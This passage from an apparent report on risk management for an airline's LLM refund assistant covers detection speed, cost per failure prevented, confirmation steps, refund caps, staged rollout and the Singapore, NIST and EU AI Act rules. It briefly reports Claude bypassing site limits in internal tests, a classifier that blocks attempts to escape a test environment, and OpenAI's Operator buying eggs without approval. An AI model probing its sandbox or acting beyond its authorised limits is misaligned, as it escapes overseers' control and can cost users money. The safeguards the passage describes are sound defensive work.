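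How quickly the airline detects a wrong payment also affects how much it can recover. A nightly comparison of payments with bookings would reveal the error within a day, when the bank may still be able to reverse the payment. If the airline waits for the rightful customer to complain, the stranger may already have spent the money. FMEA's detectability score usually covers only whether existing checks will catch a failure, so the airline should also record how long detection is expected to take.

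The quickest detection happens before the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the false tip, Anthropic shut down the automated process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

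### From priorities to action

Some failures are much cheaper to prevent than others, so the failure with the largest expected loss is not always the best one to spend money on. The table compares four measures the airline might consider, again with invented figures.

| Measure | Monthly cost | Failures prevented | Loss avoided | Avoided per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program repairs broken formatting | $200 | 1,800 of A | $1,800 | $9 |
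| Staff review the 2,000 least confident refusals | $10,000 | 150 of B | $12,000 | $1.20 |
| Staff review all 20,000 refusals | $100,000 | 300 of B | $24,000 | $0.24 |
| A program compares payments with bookings | $1,000 | 9 of C | $45,000 | $45 |

The payment check is the best investment. Failure A has the smallest expected loss, but fixing it comes next because the repair is cheap. Reviewing every refusal costs more than it saves the airline. This would be true even if the airline valued each wrongful refusal at the customer's loss of $240, since the review would avoid $72,000 in losses. At that value, reviewing only the least confident tenth of refusals would avoid $36,000 in losses for $10,000, which is a good reason to keep this smaller review.

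A confirmation step helps when the person confirming can see the error. Before paying, the application could show the customer the amount, the booking and the last digits of the card. The application's code has to require this step. OpenAI's Operator bought Fowler's eggs without asking because its request for approval depended on the model and sometimes didn't appear. If an application asks for confirmation too often, people may start to click through without reading.

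Spending limits make failures less severe without making the assistant more accurate. The airline could require staff approval for refunds above $1,000 and cap the daily total. If it pays 70,000 refunds a month averaging $240, it usually pays about $560,000 a day. A cap of $700,000 would leave room for busy days. On an ordinary day, it would stop a fault that repeated payments after about $140,000 in extra refunds.

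Human reviewers also make mistakes. IMDA notes that a high volume of outputs is hard to check thoroughly and leads to fatigue and excessive trust in the machine. Reviewers may therefore make better decisions on 2,000 well-chosen cases than on 20,000.

With a staged release, the airline gives a new version to a small share of customers first, which limits the damage from a large new fault. At 1% of requests, the new version handles about 1,000 in a month. If it wrongly refuses 3% of them, ten times the normal rate, the airline should see about 30 cases instead of three. But C, at its normal rate, would have only about a 10% chance of appearing even once, so this stage provides almost no information about rare faults.

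The payment check is a better signal because it records every wrong payment the assistant proposes, including those it blocks. If the assistant normally proposes ten wrong payments a month, the airline could decide in advance to return to the previous version whenever the check records three or more in a day. At the normal rate, this would happen by chance about once every seven months. If an update made wrong proposals ten times as common, there would be a 65% chance of reaching the threshold on the first day and an 88% chance of reaching it by the second. The check would have blocked most of those payments.

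Restoring the old version does not recover money already paid out. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that being able to undo actions matters most when no person checks those actions first. The airline could hold each refund for 24 hours. Customers would wait a day longer, but the airline could still reverse any failure it discovered in that time.

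### What official guidance and law ask for

Singapore's Starter Kit, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the EU's AI Act all cover both likelihood and severity. They differ mainly in legal force and practical detail.

| | Starter Kit | NIST framework | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
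| **Main concern** | Safety and reliability of LLM applications | Harm to people, organisations and the environment | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| **Who sets the limits** | The organisation, before testing | The organisation | The provider, before testing, within what the law allows |
| **After launch** | Monitoring, with new tests after changes or user feedback | Regular monitoring, with a way to switch the system off | Risk management and consistent performance throughout the system's life |

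The Starter Kit is the most practical of the three for a company testing a chatbot. It lists factors that make a failure more severe, such as vulnerable users, an audience outside the company, and connections to other systems. It also lists factors that make failure more likely, such as open-ended questions, complex tasks and little human oversight. The refund assistant talks to the public, handles free text and can pay money automatically, so it would rate high on both severity and likelihood. But version 1.0 focuses on applications that produce text, and IMDA leaves testing agents to future versions. A company following it closely could test the assistant's messages to customers and still miss the payment to a stranger.

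NIST's framework, published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST recommends prioritising risks by their impact, likelihood and the resources available to treat them. It deliberately sets no level of acceptable risk, and the framework does not specify how many times a tester should run each request.

Several of the researchers who wrote the reliability study also contributed to Princeton University's letter responding to NIST's request for comments on the security of AI agents. The request included the risk that a model could cause harm even if nobody had attacked or tampered with it. The letter recommends minimum reliability scores before an agent leaves its test environment, repeated evaluation at regular intervals, and incident reports modelled on those in aviation. It also urges NIST to standardise tests with repeated runs and altered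 conditions.

In its framework, NIST names "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI and asks organisations to demonstrate that their systems meet this standard before deployment. The letter undersells the framework by describing it as covering adversarial security but not fully covering reliability. The researchers are right, though, that the framework lacks a method for demonstrating reliability.

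The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to repeat the process throughout the system's life. The provider must remove risks through design where technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand.

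Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from its interaction with people or other systems. Neither article sets a general failure rate, so a provider will need technical standards and its own evidence to show what is "appropriate".

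A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, exam grading and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Airline refunds are not on the list, so Articles 9 and 15 would probably not apply to the refund assistant even then. If they did, the airline could not rank failures by its own costs alone, because the Act protects the people affected. Other law already applies to the airline, as the Air Canada ruling showed.
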